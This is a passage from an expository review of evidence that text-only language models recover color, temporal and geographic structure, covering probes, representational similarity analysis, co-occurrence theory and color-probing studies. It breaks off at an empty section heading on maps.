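# Evidence that text-only language models recover the perceptual and spatial structure of the world

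## What text-only learning is and how recovered structure is measured

A text-only language model is a neural network trained on written text, including computer code, but not on images, sound, video or robot data. During training it processes the words "red", "orange" and "blue" many times but never receives a color as input. Sighted people judge red to be more similar to orange than to blue. The question is whether a text-only model can learn to represent facts like this, including which cities are near each other and what happens to a glass that falls on stone.

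Grounding is the connection of words to what they refer to, through perception or action. A text-only model has no grounding of its own, so the studies look for relations between things, which text might convey, rather than for what red looks like. *Symbols and grounding in large language models* (Pavlick, 2023) compares this to being lost in the woods, where someone who learns which way is north and which is east can work out south and west. Similarly, a model that had learned the right relations between color words would need only a few examples to connect all of them to colors. The paper also describes the limiting case, in which some mapping preserves every concept and every relation between concepts. Any computation on grounded representations could then run on the ungrounded ones with the same result. The methods below measure how close real models come to such a match, usually in one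 small domain.

The question matters because animals had perception and a sense of space long before language existed, and human infants look, reach and crawl before they talk. Some researchers expect artificial intelligence to need the same foundation. They think words are labels for things a creature already perceives, so a system that starts from the labels has nothing to attach them to. If models recover much of the perceptual structure from text alone, that would suggest that perception doesn't have to come before language in every intelligent system, even though it did in animals and the text was written by people who can see and touch.

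### Word vectors and activations

Most current language models learn by next-word prediction. The training program splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model assigns a probability to every token that might come next, and the program adjusts the model's internal weights so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. Nothing in this procedure refers to color or place, but a model will better predict the end of "the paint was not quite red, more of an" if its weights reflect which colors are similar. Some older models, such as BERT, instead learn by filling in missing words in a sentence.

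The simplest product of word statistics is a static word vector, a fixed list of numbers for each word, computed from which words occur near it. Word2vec, GloVe and fastText are the common methods. A still simpler version uses pointwise mutual information (PMI), which measures how much more often two words occur together than they would by chance. A static vector doesn't change with context, so "orange" has the same vector whether it means the color, the fruit or the Dutch royal house.

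Activations are the numbers a neural network computes internally while it processes an input. They depend on context, so the word "orange" gets different numbers in "she painted the door orange" and "he peeled an orange". They also change from layer to layer. In the Llama-2 models, text-only systems that Meta released in 2023, each layer computes between 4,096 and 8,192 numbers per token, depending on the size of the model. These numbers are unlabeled, so a researcher who wants to know whether they contain a latitude or a color needs a way to read it out.

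### Linear probes and R²

A linear probe is a linear regression that predicts some property from activations. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, assembled the names of 39,585 places around the world, ran them through Llama-2, saved the activations at the last token of each name, and fitted a probe for latitude and longitude. If $A$ is the table of activations, with one row per place, and $Y$ the table of true coordinates, the probe is the set of weights $W$ that minimizes

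$$\|Y - AW\|^2 + \lambda\|W\|^2.$$

The first term is the squared error of the predictions. The second penalizes large weights, because a regression with thousands of weights could otherwise memorize its examples.

Suppose, to take a tiny invented case, that a model had only two activations per city name, $a$ and $b$, and that fitting a probe on a hundred cities produced the rule latitude = 10$a$ + 5$b$. The test is whether the rule works for held-out cities, meaning cities that took no part in the fitting:

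| Held-out city | $a$ | $b$ | Predicted latitude | True latitude (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caracas | 1 | 1.2 | 16 | 10 |
| Cairo | 2 | 1.6 | 28 | 30 |
| Prague | 4 | 1.2 | 46 | 50 |

The usual score is R², the share of the variation in the true values that the predictions account for. The three errors are 6, 2 and 4 degrees, and their squares add up to 56. The true latitudes are 20, 0 and 20 degrees from their mean of 30, and those squares add up to 800, so R² is 1 − 56/800, or 0.93. A probe that guessed the mean every time would score 0, and a worse one would score below 0. On held-out places around the world, Gurnee and Tegmark's probe for the largest Llama-2 model scored 0.91.

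A flexible probe can still make a model seem to encode more structure than it does. One way to check for this is to fit the probe again on a randomized version of the same task. Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021), in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, did this for color in three text-only models, BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA. Their probe predicted a color's position in CIELAB, a three-dimensional color space in which distance approximates perceived difference and the axes are lightness, red to green, and blue to yellow. They then swapped the coordinates at random, so that a sample people call red might have the coordinates of olive, and fitted the probe again. The probe's selectivity is the variance explained with the true coordinates minus the variance explained with the swapped ones. A probe that relied on memorization would do about as well on both versions,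 so its selectivity would be near zero.

### Representational similarity analysis

Representational similarity analysis (RSA), a method from neuroscience, measures whether the same pairs of items are similar in two systems, without fitting a probe. In the CIELAB color space, red and orange as web browsers display them lie about 61 units apart, red and blue about 176, and orange and blue about 199. Suppose that a model's activations for the three words give a similarity of 0.8 for red and orange, 0.3 for red and blue, and 0.5 for orange and blue. Red and orange are the closest pair in both systems, but the most distant pair is orange and blue in CIELAB and red and blue in the model. Ranking the three pairs against each other takes three comparisons, of which two give the same order in both systems and one gives opposite orders. Kendall's τ, the usual score, is the number of agreements minus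 the number of disagreements, divided by the total: (2 − 1)/3, or 0.33. Identical orderings score 1, and unrelated ones average 0.

Abdou and colleagues applied RSA to the 18 color words that people used most often in a naming task, which makes 153 pairs. When they shuffled the colors among the words, the correlations were no longer statistically significant.

RSA and linear probes can give different results for the same model. A probe uses whatever combination of activations best predicts color, so it can find color in a representation that mostly concerns other things. But the researcher supplies the right answers during fitting, and some of the geometry may come from those answers. RSA uses the whole representation, so associations unrelated to color, such as "orange" with juice or "violet" with other flowers, lower the score even where the color relations are right. Pavlick thinks such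 mixed results should be expected, since the meaning of a color word includes more than the color's appearance. A low RSA score is therefore poor evidence that a model lacks the color relations.

### Decoded, used, reasoned with

A good probe score shows that information can be decoded from a model. Whether the model uses that information and whether it can reason with it are two separate questions.

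Gurnee and Tegmark point out that a probe could produce a decent map of the world even if the model stored only which country each place is in. The probe could assign every French town the coordinates of central France and every Kenyan town those of central Kenya, so the map's geometry would come entirely from the coordinates used in fitting. To test for this, they fitted probes with whole countries left out and checked where the missing places landed. For each place, they measured the share of other places whose predicted locations were closer to its true location than its own prediction was. Random guessing would give 0.5. In the largest Llama-2 model, the share rose from 0.07 to 0.16 when the place's country was left out. The missing countries landed in roughly the right direction but not in the right position. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model had learned the geometry,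 and concede that a hierarchy of regional labels that ignores national borders could produce the same pattern.

To show that a model uses the information a probe finds, a researcher has to change something inside the model and observe the output. Gurnee and Tegmark found neurons, the network's individual units, whose values track place or date. They gave the smallest Llama-2 model a sentence stating that a famous song, film or book "was written in 19". When they held one of the time neurons at a series of fixed values, the predicted decade changed for all three works. Pavlick explains that without such a causal link to behavior, a critic can dismiss a decodable representation as a by-product.

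A model reasons with its geography if it can combine positions to answer a question whose answer it has not read, such as which countries a straight line from Cairo to Prague would cross. Such tests can mislead, because a model may answer correctly by remembering a sentence or incorrectly because the question was awkwardly worded. Pavlick argues that performance alone, good or bad, gives only limited insight into the underlying competence. A map of where things are also contains much less than an account of how they move and affect one another. Gurnee and Tegmark conjecture that the maps they found are part of a larger causal model of the world, but say they have not shown this.

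### Which models are still text-only

A vision-trained model is one whose training included images, even if a researcher tests it with text alone. Most of the leading models of 2026 are vision-trained. If one of them places orange next to red, it may have learned this from photographs, so the result cannot show what a model can learn from text alone.

Text also contains measurements of the visible world. Web pages specify colors by hexadecimal codes, in which three pairs of digits give the amounts of red, green and blue light on a scale from 0 to 255. Red is FF0000, orange is FFA500 and blue is 0000FF. Red and orange differ by 165 on one of the three scales, while red and blue differ by 255 on two, so a model that had processed enough web code could work out that red is closer to orange than to blue by something like subtraction. Encyclopedia articles give the latitude and longitude of towns,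 and many web pages include written descriptions of their pictures. A model that has learned from all of this is still text-only, but a positive result doesn't show whether it recovered the structure from ordinary talk about the world or from tables of numbers.

Deciding between those explanations requires access to the training data, which few developers publish. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, is an exception. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, released with all of their training data, so a researcher can search the corpus for color codes and captions. According to the institute's summary, quoted by the blogger Simon Willison, the corpus contains about 9.3 trillion tokens of web pages, scientific PDFs converted to text, code, mathematics and encyclopedic writing.

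For other open-weight models (models that anyone can download), readers have to rely on the makers' statements, which vary in strength.

- OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) is the plainest: OpenAI trained both models on "a text-only dataset with trillions of tokens".
- NVIDIA lists text as the modality of the more than 20 trillion tokens behind Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, a model of 2026.
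- DeepSeek (2026) gives text as the only modality of V4-Pro and V4-Flash, which it released in April, but describes their training data only as public or licensed. The technical paper, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), adds that work on multimodal capabilities is still under way, which makes earlier training on images unlikely.
- The Chinese company Z.ai states on its documentation page *GLM-5.3* that this model "currently supports text-only inputs". That concerns what a user may send, and leaves the training data open. Z.ai's *Model Overview* calls a sibling, GLM-5.3-Flash, the first native multimodal model in the series, so GLM-5.3 itself is probably text-only in training as well.

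At least one of these models is a major one. GLM-5.3 effectively tied with Kimi K3, then the leading open-weight model, on an index of intelligence benchmarks, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, a news item from August 2026.

Developers are nevertheless moving away from text-only training. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes DeepSeek's next model, which was trained on both images and text from the start of pretraining, on a corpus of 45 trillion tokens. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes the further training, on images and audio, of Apertus 1.0, an open text model in sizes of 8 and 70 billion parameters. The Apertus models allow an unusual experiment, since a researcher could fit the same color probe to one network before and after its training on images. The comparison would not isolate the effect of vision, because the added training also included audio.

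## Why word statistics can carry the shape of color, time and space

A theory from 2025 and 2026 explains how counts of which words appear near each other can give word vectors the shape of a calendar or a map. Its proofs concern static word vectors, but several of its predictions also fit the activations of larger language models.

### Pointwise mutual information

Two common words often occur near each other simply because both are common. Pointwise mutual information corrects for this. If $P(x)$ is the probability that a randomly chosen word of the corpus is $x$, and $P(x,y)$ the probability that a randomly chosen pair of nearby words is $x$ and $y$, then

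$$\mathrm{PMI}(x,y) = \log\frac{P(x,y)}{P(x)\,P(y)}.$$

Suppose "January" and "February" each make up one word in a thousand. If words were distributed independently, one in a million pairs of nearby words (usually words within a few words of each other) would be "January" with "February". If the true figure is four in a million, the PMI is log 4, or about 1.39. A pair that occurs as often as chance predicts has a PMI of 0, and one that occurs less often than that has a negative PMI.

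Word2vec trains on a corpus by adjusting the words' vectors so that words that occur together get a large inner product (the sum of the products of their corresponding entries) and randomly paired words get a small one. In 2014, Levy and Goldberg proved in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization* that if the vectors have enough entries, the best solution makes each inner product equal to the PMI of the two words minus a constant. Word2vec therefore compresses a large table of PMI values, with a row and a column for every word, even though it never computes those values directly.

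The vectors used in practice are too short to reproduce the whole table. A vocabulary of 25,000 words has about 312 million pairs, but vectors of 300 numbers each give the program only 7.5 million numbers to adjust. The shape the vectors take therefore depends on which part of the table the compression preserves.

### The leading eigenvectors

Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, answered this for a close approximation of word2vec. They replace the PMI table with a matrix $M^\star$ whose entries are

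$$M^\star_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij} - P_iP_j}{\tfrac12\,(P_{ij} + P_iP_j)}.$$

For most pairs this is close to the PMI. In the example, January and February get 1.2, compared with a PMI of 1.39. But the entries stay between −2 and 2, whereas the PMI of two words that never occur together is minus infinity.

An eigenvector of this matrix assigns a number to every word, and multiplying it by the matrix only scales it by a constant, its eigenvalue. The matrix is a sum of terms, one built from each eigenvector and weighted by its eigenvalue, so the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues give the best short summary of the matrix. The theorem is that training finds exactly this summary. A word's vector with $d$ entries holds the word's values in the $d$ leading eigenvectors, each multiplied by the square root of its eigenvalue. On Wikipedia, the first few eigenvectors correspond to the broad topics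 of biography, government and geography.

The proof assumes that the training objective is a simplified version of word2vec's, the word pairs have a particular weighting, the vectors start out very small, and training takes tiny steps using the full statistics instead of random samples. The first two assumptions are real departures from word2vec, so the team tested how much they matter on analogy questions (man is to woman as king is to what?). Word2vec answered 68.0% correctly, the simplified model 65.1%, and vectors computed directly from $M^\star$ 66.3%. Vectors computed the same way from the raw PMI table scored 8.4%, because they mostly fit the huge negative entries for pairs that hardly ever occur together.

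### Translation symmetry

The eigenvectors of a matrix of 25,000 words generally have to come out of a computer. For words that name positions in time or space, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, found that one can write them down. They assume that the rate at which two such words co-occur, relative to chance, depends only on the distance between the things the words name:

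$$P_{ij} = P_iP_j\,\tilde C(\text{distance between } i \text{ and } j).$$

January and February are as far apart as November and December, so both pairs should appear together more often than chance by the same factor. Each entry of $M^\star$ is then a function $C$ of only the distance between the two months. This is called translation symmetry, meaning that the entry stays the same if both months move forward by the same number of places.

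The rest is a short calculation. Place $n$ words at equal intervals around a ring and number them from 0. Take as a candidate pattern the wave $\cos(2\pi kj/n)$, which goes through $k$ full cycles on its way around. Multiplying it by the matrix gives each word $i$ a weighted sum of the values at all the words, where a word $d$ steps away has the weight $C(d)$:

$$\sum_d C(d)\cos\frac{2\pi k(i+d)}{n} = \cos\frac{2\pi ki}{n}\sum_d C(d)\cos\frac{2\pi kd}{n} \;-\; \sin\frac{2\pi ki}{n}\sum_d C(d)\sin\frac{2\pi kd}{n}.$$

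The last sum is zero because the words $d$ steps ahead and $d$ steps behind have the same weight and opposite sines. This leaves the original wave times a constant, $\lambda_k = \sum_d C(d)\cos(2\pi kd/n)$, so the wave is an eigenvector whatever the function $C$ looks like. By the same argument, the sine wave with the same $k$ is an eigenvector with the same eigenvalue.

Karkada and colleagues write the resulting vector for word $i$, after subtracting the average of all the vectors in the set $S$, as

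$$w_i = \sqrt{\tfrac{2}{|S|}}\;\big[\sqrt{\lambda_1}\cos(k_1x_i),\ \sqrt{\lambda_1}\sin(k_1x_i),\ \sqrt{\lambda_2}\cos(k_2x_i),\ \sqrt{\lambda_2}\sin(k_2x_i),\ \dots\big],$$

where $x_i$ is the word's position in the world, $|S|$ the number of words in the set and $k_1, k_2, \dots$ the frequencies of the waves. The first two entries are the cosine and sine of one angle, times a common factor, and points of that form lie on a circle. The function $C$ decides only how large each wave is. If co-occurrence falls off smoothly with distance, the slowest waves have the largest eigenvalues and the circle dominates.

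### An example with four seasons

Four words are enough to do this by hand. Let the matrix entry be 1 for a season with itself, 0.4 for adjacent seasons and 0.1 for opposite ones. In the order winter, spring, summer, autumn,

$$M = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0.4 & 0.1 & 0.4\\ 0.4 & 1 & 0.4 & 0.1\\ 0.1 & 0.4 & 1 & 0.4\\ 0.4 & 0.1 & 0.4 & 1\end{pmatrix}.$$

There are four eigenvectors:

| Pattern | Winter | Spring | Summer | Autumn | Eigenvalue |
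|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.9 |
| Cosine wave | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Sine wave | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0.9 |
| Alternating | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0.3 |

We can check the cosine wave by multiplying the rows of the matrix by it. The first row gives 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, which is 0.9 times winter's value of 1. The second row gives 0.4 − 0.4 = 0, which is 0.9 times spring's value of 0.

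The constant pattern is the same for every season, so subtracting the average removes it. The two patterns with eigenvalue 0.9 put each season at a distance of $\sqrt{2/4}\times\sqrt{0.9}$, about 0.67, from the center. Winter lands at (0.67, 0), spring at (0, 0.67), summer at (−0.67, 0) and autumn at (0, −0.67). The six similarities between pairs of words alone therefore produce a ring in calendar order. A model that stores only two numbers per season would keep the ring and lose the alternating pattern.

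### Months, years and places in real text

Real co-occurrence counts follow the symmetry only roughly. Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, measured how closely the counts for the months follow it in a 17-million-word extract of Wikipedia. They replaced every entry in the month table with the average for all pairs the same number of months apart, and these averages accounted for 87% of the variation in the original entries. In the vectors, consecutive months were a median of 31 degrees apart around the circle, compared with 30 degrees for twelve equal steps.

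Karkada and colleagues used a larger corpus, 2.72 billion tokens of Wikipedia, and found that co-occurrence between months falls roughly exponentially with the time between them. The months' static vectors form the predicted circle, and so do their activations in Gemma 2 2B, a small text-only model from Google. "May" is an exception because its static vector mixes the month with the verb, so the team left it out when they computed the axes of the circle. Gemma's activations for "May" were also out of place when the prompt was the bare word, but the distortion faded through the layers when the prompt began "The month of the year is".

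Unlike months, years don't wrap around, so their eigenvectors are still waves but don't complete a whole number of cycles. The first runs roughly from low at one end of the period to high at the other, and the second forms an arch. Plotted against each other, they give an open, bent curve, to which the faster waves add ripples. The curve for 1700 to 2020 has kinks at the two world wars, because Wikipedia has so many articles about those years that they don't fit the pattern of other years. In *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) found a broader departure from strict translation symmetry, which would space years evenly. In GPT-2 small, a text-only model from 2019, twentieth-century years appear to follow a logarithmic scale, with larger distances between more recent years.

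Places need two coordinates, so their shape is a curved sheet. On a regular grid, the theory gives a sheet that is faithful in the middle and distorted at the edges. American states are not on a grid, so Karkada and colleagues numerically computed the eigenvectors of an idealized table in which the co-occurrence of two states falls exponentially with the distance between their centers. The leading eigenvectors are patterns that change slowly across the map, and they resemble the patterns in the static vectors and in Gemma 2. This evidence is weaker than the evidence for the months. It consists of side-by-side maps, and the team chose the idealized table's two parameters by visual inspection. They also left out Gemma's first pattern because it only separated states with two-token names, such as West Virginia, from the rest.

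Storan and colleagues extend the mathematics from rings and grids to any group of symmetries. For objects in the night sky, the relevant symmetry is rotation in three dimensions, and the waves become their equivalents on a sphere. In *Sky sphere representation in language models* (2026), Berdnikov and Liokumovich had already decoded the positions of 188 stars, constellations and other objects from language-model activations. Storan and colleagues looked for the same structure in four old astronomy books totaling only 131,000 tokens. Vectors computed from the books matched the true positions with a median cosine of 0.68, where 1 would be a perfect match, which is far too imprecise for a usable star chart.

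Color is the least certain case. Hues form a ring, so the theory would predict a color wheel if color words co-occurred according to their distance in hue. Karkada and colleagues did not test this, but they cite Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, who found that colors in an OpenAI text-embedding model lie on a cycle of hues. OpenAI has not published that model's training data, so this can't count as a text-only result. Co-occurrence also may not track color similarity. "Black" and "white" often occur together despite being at opposite ends of the lightness scale, and "red," "white" and "blue" occur together because of flags. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) likewise allows that the mapping from color similarity to co-occurrence may be imperfect. In *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (2026), the color representations of text-only models were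 compact and similar across languages but did not match perceptual color space.

### Why a linear probe can read off coordinates

A linear probe can only add up activations with fixed weights, and it is not obvious why that should be enough to recover a latitude from a bent sheet. The reason is that a straight line is itself a sum of waves. For positions between −1 and 1,

$$x = \frac{2}{\pi}\Big(\sin \pi x - \tfrac12\sin 2\pi x + \tfrac13\sin 3\pi x - \dots\Big).$$

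The vectors already contain the waves, so the probe only has to find their weights. The first sine wave accounts for 61% of the variation in position, the first two for 76% and the first ten for 94%. Karkada and colleagues prove more generally that the squared error left after the probe uses $r$ components shrinks at least as fast as $r^{-1/D}$, where $D$ is the number of dimensions of the thing described. Halving this bound takes twice as many components for a calendar ($D = 1$) and four times as many for a map ($D = 2$).

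If pairwise word counts that depend roughly on distance are enough for linear decoding, then a successful linear probe, such as one that recovers the coordinates of real cities, shows only that the network has a map. That map could be contained in a good summary of the word counts, without the network having built anything more elaborate.

### Erasing the months' co-occurrences

The months form a circle even without direct evidence from lists and date ranges, where writers name them in order. Karkada and colleagues describe their test as removing all sentences in which two months co-occur. In practice, they edited the co-occurrence table instead of the text, setting every month–month entry to the value it would have if the two words met only by chance. They then computed vectors with 1,000 entries for a vocabulary of 25,000 words. The months still formed a circle in the right order, and the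 inner products between their vectors were close to the erased values.

The information must have come from other words. "Ski" occurs more with "December" than with "August", and "beach" the other way around. Karkada and colleagues treat the time of year as a hidden variable $t$ that raises and lowers the frequency of many words at once. Word $i$ has a peak season $t_i$, and its probability at time $t$ is

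$$P(i\mid t) = P(i)\,\big(1 + g(t - t_i)\big),$$

where $g$ is highest at zero and averages zero over the year. If two words depend on each other only through the season, the chance of finding both at time $t$ is the product of two such expressions. Averaged over the year, the terms with a single $g$ vanish and the product of the two $g$'s remains. That product depends only on how far apart the two peak seasons are. So translation symmetry, which the earlier derivation had to assume, follows here from the hidden variable.

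This also makes the pattern hard to destroy. The leading eigenvalues grow in proportion to the number of seasonal words, while the erased block always has 144 entries. With a thousand seasonal words, the table has a million entries, and losing 144 hardly moves the leading eigenvectors. Compression is essential because, in the simplest version of the theory, vectors with enough dimensions to reproduce every entry would reproduce the erasure too. Vectors with fewer dimensions keep only the patterns that many words share, and those patterns restore the months to their places.

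The team checked the explanation with much smaller tables. Ten strongly seasonal words were enough to restore the order of the twelve months, even with no direct connections between the months, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not enough. As the team added more seasonal words, the error fell roughly as one over the square root of their number. Randomly chosen words did worse. However, the team had picked the seasonal words by how their vectors related to those of the months, so they were not an independent sample.

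A similar account covers yes-or-no properties such as male and royal. Korchinski, Karkada and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, showed that if hidden properties of this kind drive co-occurrence, the leading eigenvectors correspond to them, and "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". This implies that a model could learn how colors relate even if writers rarely compare red with orange, as long as hue, like the season, affects which of many other words they use, though nobody has yet run the erasure test on color words.

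### What relations leave open

In the seasons example, moving every season one place around the ring or reversing the ring's direction leaves the similarity matrix unchanged. Four rotations, each with or without a reversal, give eight ways to match the ring to the real year, and the similarities fit all eight equally well. We can therefore infer from the similarities that winter is opposite summer, but not which of the two is cold.

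The same holds for maps. Karkada and colleagues note that shifting, rotating or reflecting the true coordinates leaves $M^\star$ unchanged, and that the function $C$ can absorb a change of scale. Co-occurrence that depends on distance alone can therefore determine a map only up to shift, rotation, reflection and scale. Someone with such a map needs the true positions of two cities to place, turn and size it, and of a third city off the line through them to tell whether it is mirrored.

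A linear probe gets the missing positions from the coordinates used to fit it, but a model with only text has to find its anchors in the text. Some are explicit. Sentences such as "it gets colder as you go north" connect a direction on the map to words outside the map, and a stated distance in kilometers supplies the scale. Less explicit anchors are also common. In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) looked for words whose static vectors are more similar to those of place names farther south, north, east or west. "Dengue" and "Madagascar" are associated with the south, British spellings such as "learnt" and "centred" with the east, and the names of American universities with the west. Some of these words have correlations of up to 0.45 with latitude or longitude, though none of them is a coordinate. The words associated with the north were a mix of academic terms, companies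 and politicians, which Barenholtz declines to interpret.

All of these anchors are also words. "North is colder" ties the map to "cold", which other sentences tie to "snow", "coat" and "shiver". Each connection rules out some ways of rotating or flipping the whole structure, so a large body of text leaves far less freedom than four seasons do. But these connections only link words to other words, not to the feeling of cold. A few examples from outside language could provide that link, as experiments with small artificial worlds have tried to do. The structure's irregularities might even make it possible to align it with one learned from images.

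### A proof about learning meaning from form

The arguments so far concern similarity. In *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) studied sameness of meaning. They asked whether a learner given only strings of symbols can work out which expressions have the same value. A year earlier, the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller had argued that a system could not learn what programs do from their source code alone. Critics replied that code contains tests, such as a line asserting that x equals 3, and that programmers mostly write tests that pass.

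Merrill and colleagues give their imaginary learner an unlimited supply of such tests. It can test whether any two expressions have the same value in any given context, and the result is always correct. It must compute a representation of each expression using finitely many tests. A second program, which cannot run any tests, must then determine from two representations whether the expressions have the same value in a given context.

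This is possible for every language in which an expression has the same value wherever it occurs. The learner goes through all possible strings in a fixed order and stops at the first one with the same value as the expression. In simple arithmetic, "2+6" and "4+4" both lead to "8", so they get the same representation. The search always ends because it eventually reaches the expression itself. The resulting representation is a position in a list of strings, which has the right equality relations but no other connection to the number eight.

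It can become impossible once values depend on context. Merrill and colleagues construct a family of small programming languages that differ only in the value of one constant, M, which is unknown to the learner and may be infinite. The programs check whether some number n is less than M. The learner can ask only finitely many questions, so there is a largest n that it has tried, say a million. If M is 1,000,001, every answer so far is the same as if M were infinite, but the two languages give different results for every n above a million. So no learner can be right about every language in the family.

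The proof requires the learner to make no errors in infinitely many contexts, for every language in the family. If n is capped, the difficulty mostly disappears, because a learner can find M by repeatedly halving the range, which takes about 20 questions for numbers up to a million. The model of meaning is also simpler than natural language, because an expression's value depends only on the surrounding text and never on the state of the world. Merrill and colleagues suspect that this difference makes natural language harder still, but they say they prove nothing about natural languages. Their impossibility result rules out a guarantee of perfect understanding from text, but it doesn't limit how accurate an approximate map of cities or colors can get.

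## Decoding color and geography from model activations

Researchers have probed text-only models most thoroughly on color and geography, because they can compare the models' activations with exact coordinates. A color has a position in CIELAB, and a town has a latitude and longitude. The models capture the broad arrangement of colors and places much more accurately than the details. Static word vectors also recover a good part of this structure.

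### Color words in BERT

Most work on color builds on the study by Abdou and colleagues, which used the 330 chips of the Munsell chart, a standard set of samples that covers the range of visible colors. In an earlier survey of American English, 51 people had named each chip with a single word of their choice. They used 122 words, some rare as color names ("puke", "seafoam"). The team kept the 18 words that came up at least 100 times, including "red", "blue", "turquoise" and "maroon".

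To get a BERT vector for each color word, the researchers put the word into 366 sentences built on three patterns, such as "the skirt is red" and "I have a red skirt", and averaged the activations. They used the same sentences for every color word to exclude differences that arise only because writers describe different things as red and as blue. For comparison, they also tested fastText vectors and rows of a PMI table.

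| Representation | RSA (Kendall's τ) | Selectivity of the linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, best layer | 0.24 | 0.76 |
| BERT, average over layers | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| fastText | 0.23 | 0.72 |
| PMI, three-word window | 0.17 | 0.71 |

A τ of 0.24 means that about 62% of the comparisons between pairs of colors have the same order in BERT as in CIELAB, compared with 50% by chance. This match is real but modest, and it is hardly better than fastText's, even though BERT's figure comes from the best of its 24 layers. BERT's average layer did worse than fastText. With only 18 words, differences of this size mean little.

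BERT's grouping of color words matches CIELAB's mostly at a broad level. In both, the nearest neighbors of "violet" include "purple", "lavender" and "pink", and the most distant words include "olive", "black" and "gray". Within such groups, the team found no consistent agreement about the order.

Some properties of a color word's use in text predict how well its similarities to other color words match CIELAB. Words that occur in many fixed phrases, like "Red Army" and "Black Death", match less well, while words that modify a wide range of nouns match better. Words that occur more often in plain assertions, such as "the banana is yellow", showed no advantage.

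### How human naming enters the color probe

The selectivity of 0.76 looks much more impressive than the RSA score, but it probably says less about BERT. The probe predicts the CIELAB position of a chip, and BERT has no vector for a chip, only for words. The team therefore gave each chip the average of the vectors of the words that people had used for it. If $p_{cw}$ is the share of people who called chip $c$ by the word $w$, and $v_w$ is that word's vector, the chip's vector is

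$$x_c = \sum_w p_{cw}\,v_w.$$

A linear probe with weights $W$ then predicts

$$x_cW = \sum_w p_{cw}\,(v_wW).$$

Each of the 18 words has a point $v_wW$ in color space. The prediction for a chip is the average of these points, weighted by how many people gave the chip each name. If 34 people call a chip red and 17 call it orange, the prediction lies a third of the way from the "red" point to the "orange" point. This is likely to be about right, because when people are split between two names, the color is usually between the two.

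The word vectors barely affect this. There are only 18 of them, each with hundreds of entries, so unless one vector is a weighted sum of others, some set of weights will map the 18 words to any 18 points. An unpenalized probe would therefore make the same predictions from random vectors as from BERT's. The actual probe penalizes large weights, so the geometry of the vectors does affect the score, but the human naming data can account for most of it.

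The study's control task doesn't rule this out, because it swaps the coordinates among the chips, which destroys the relation between names and colors along with everything else. To isolate the model's contribution, a control would keep each chip's names and coordinates and swap the vectors among the 18 words.

The published scores fit this explanation. Selectivity stays between 0.70 and 0.78 for everything from a PMI table to ELECTRA. The smallest BERT tested has a selectivity of 0.73, close to the largest version's 0.76, even though its RSA score is only 0.08. RSA doesn't have the same problem because it uses the naming data only to locate each word in CIELAB, and the similarities between word vectors come from the model alone. The RSA scores, which generally rose with model size, are therefore the better evidence that text-only models encode color relations.

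The probe placed yellow, orange and red chips more accurately than blue and green ones. Abdou and colleagues connect this to research showing that people communicate warm colors more efficiently, perhaps because the objects they care about tend to be warm-colored and backgrounds cool. The naming data could also contribute to the difference. Two chips that all 51 people call green have identical vectors, so no probe could tell them apart, and any word that covers a large area of the chart will produce many such errors. However, the word-by-word RSA scores also tend to be higher for warm colors, which gives the finding some independent support.

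In preliminary tests, two vision-trained models, VisualBERT and VideoBERT, gave about the same results as text-only models. This could mean that images add little to how such models represent color words, or equally that the tests are not sensitive enough to detect what images add.

### Color in larger models

Later studies used larger models and more complex descriptions, and found weaker matches. *Perceptual Structure in the Absence of Grounding for LLMs* (2023) replaced the single words with more complex and subjective color descriptions and found low alignment with color space.

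*Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* covers five text-only models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen2.5 families. The color descriptions range from "dark green" to invented ones like "garden's darkest night". The paper uses centered kernel alignment, which, like RSA, compares two complete tables of similarities, and gives a score of 1 when the tables match up to scale. On random samples of 122 English descriptions, each model's best layer scored between 0.20 and 0.26, and its last layer between 0.08 and 0.17.

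The scores depend heavily on the wording. The best layers reached 0.31 to 0.41 for descriptions that contain a basic color term, such as "bright red", but only 0.07 to 0.10 for the rest, such as "dull teal". Some of this gap is expected, since a vector for "shark skin" also has to represent a good deal about sharks. But the gap suggests that the earlier study, which used 18 common words in plain sentences, tested a favorable case.

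In Llama, Mistral and Qwen, the best match in these samples was at layer 0, before the network has combined the words. The representation there is an average of one fixed vector per token, so it is a kind of static word vector. Processing in later layers worsens the match with color space. The paper explains this by saying that later layers serve next-word prediction, for which fine differences of hue are rarely useful.

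Linear probes on the same models did very well at the easier task of sorting descriptions into warm and cool colors. A probe on layer 6 of Mistral reached 96.7% accuracy. A probe only needs to identify which color word a description contains or suggests to do this, so the result doesn't show whether the model places orange between red and yellow. None of these measurements show how a model would rate the similarity of two colors if asked.

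### Maps from newspapers and word vectors

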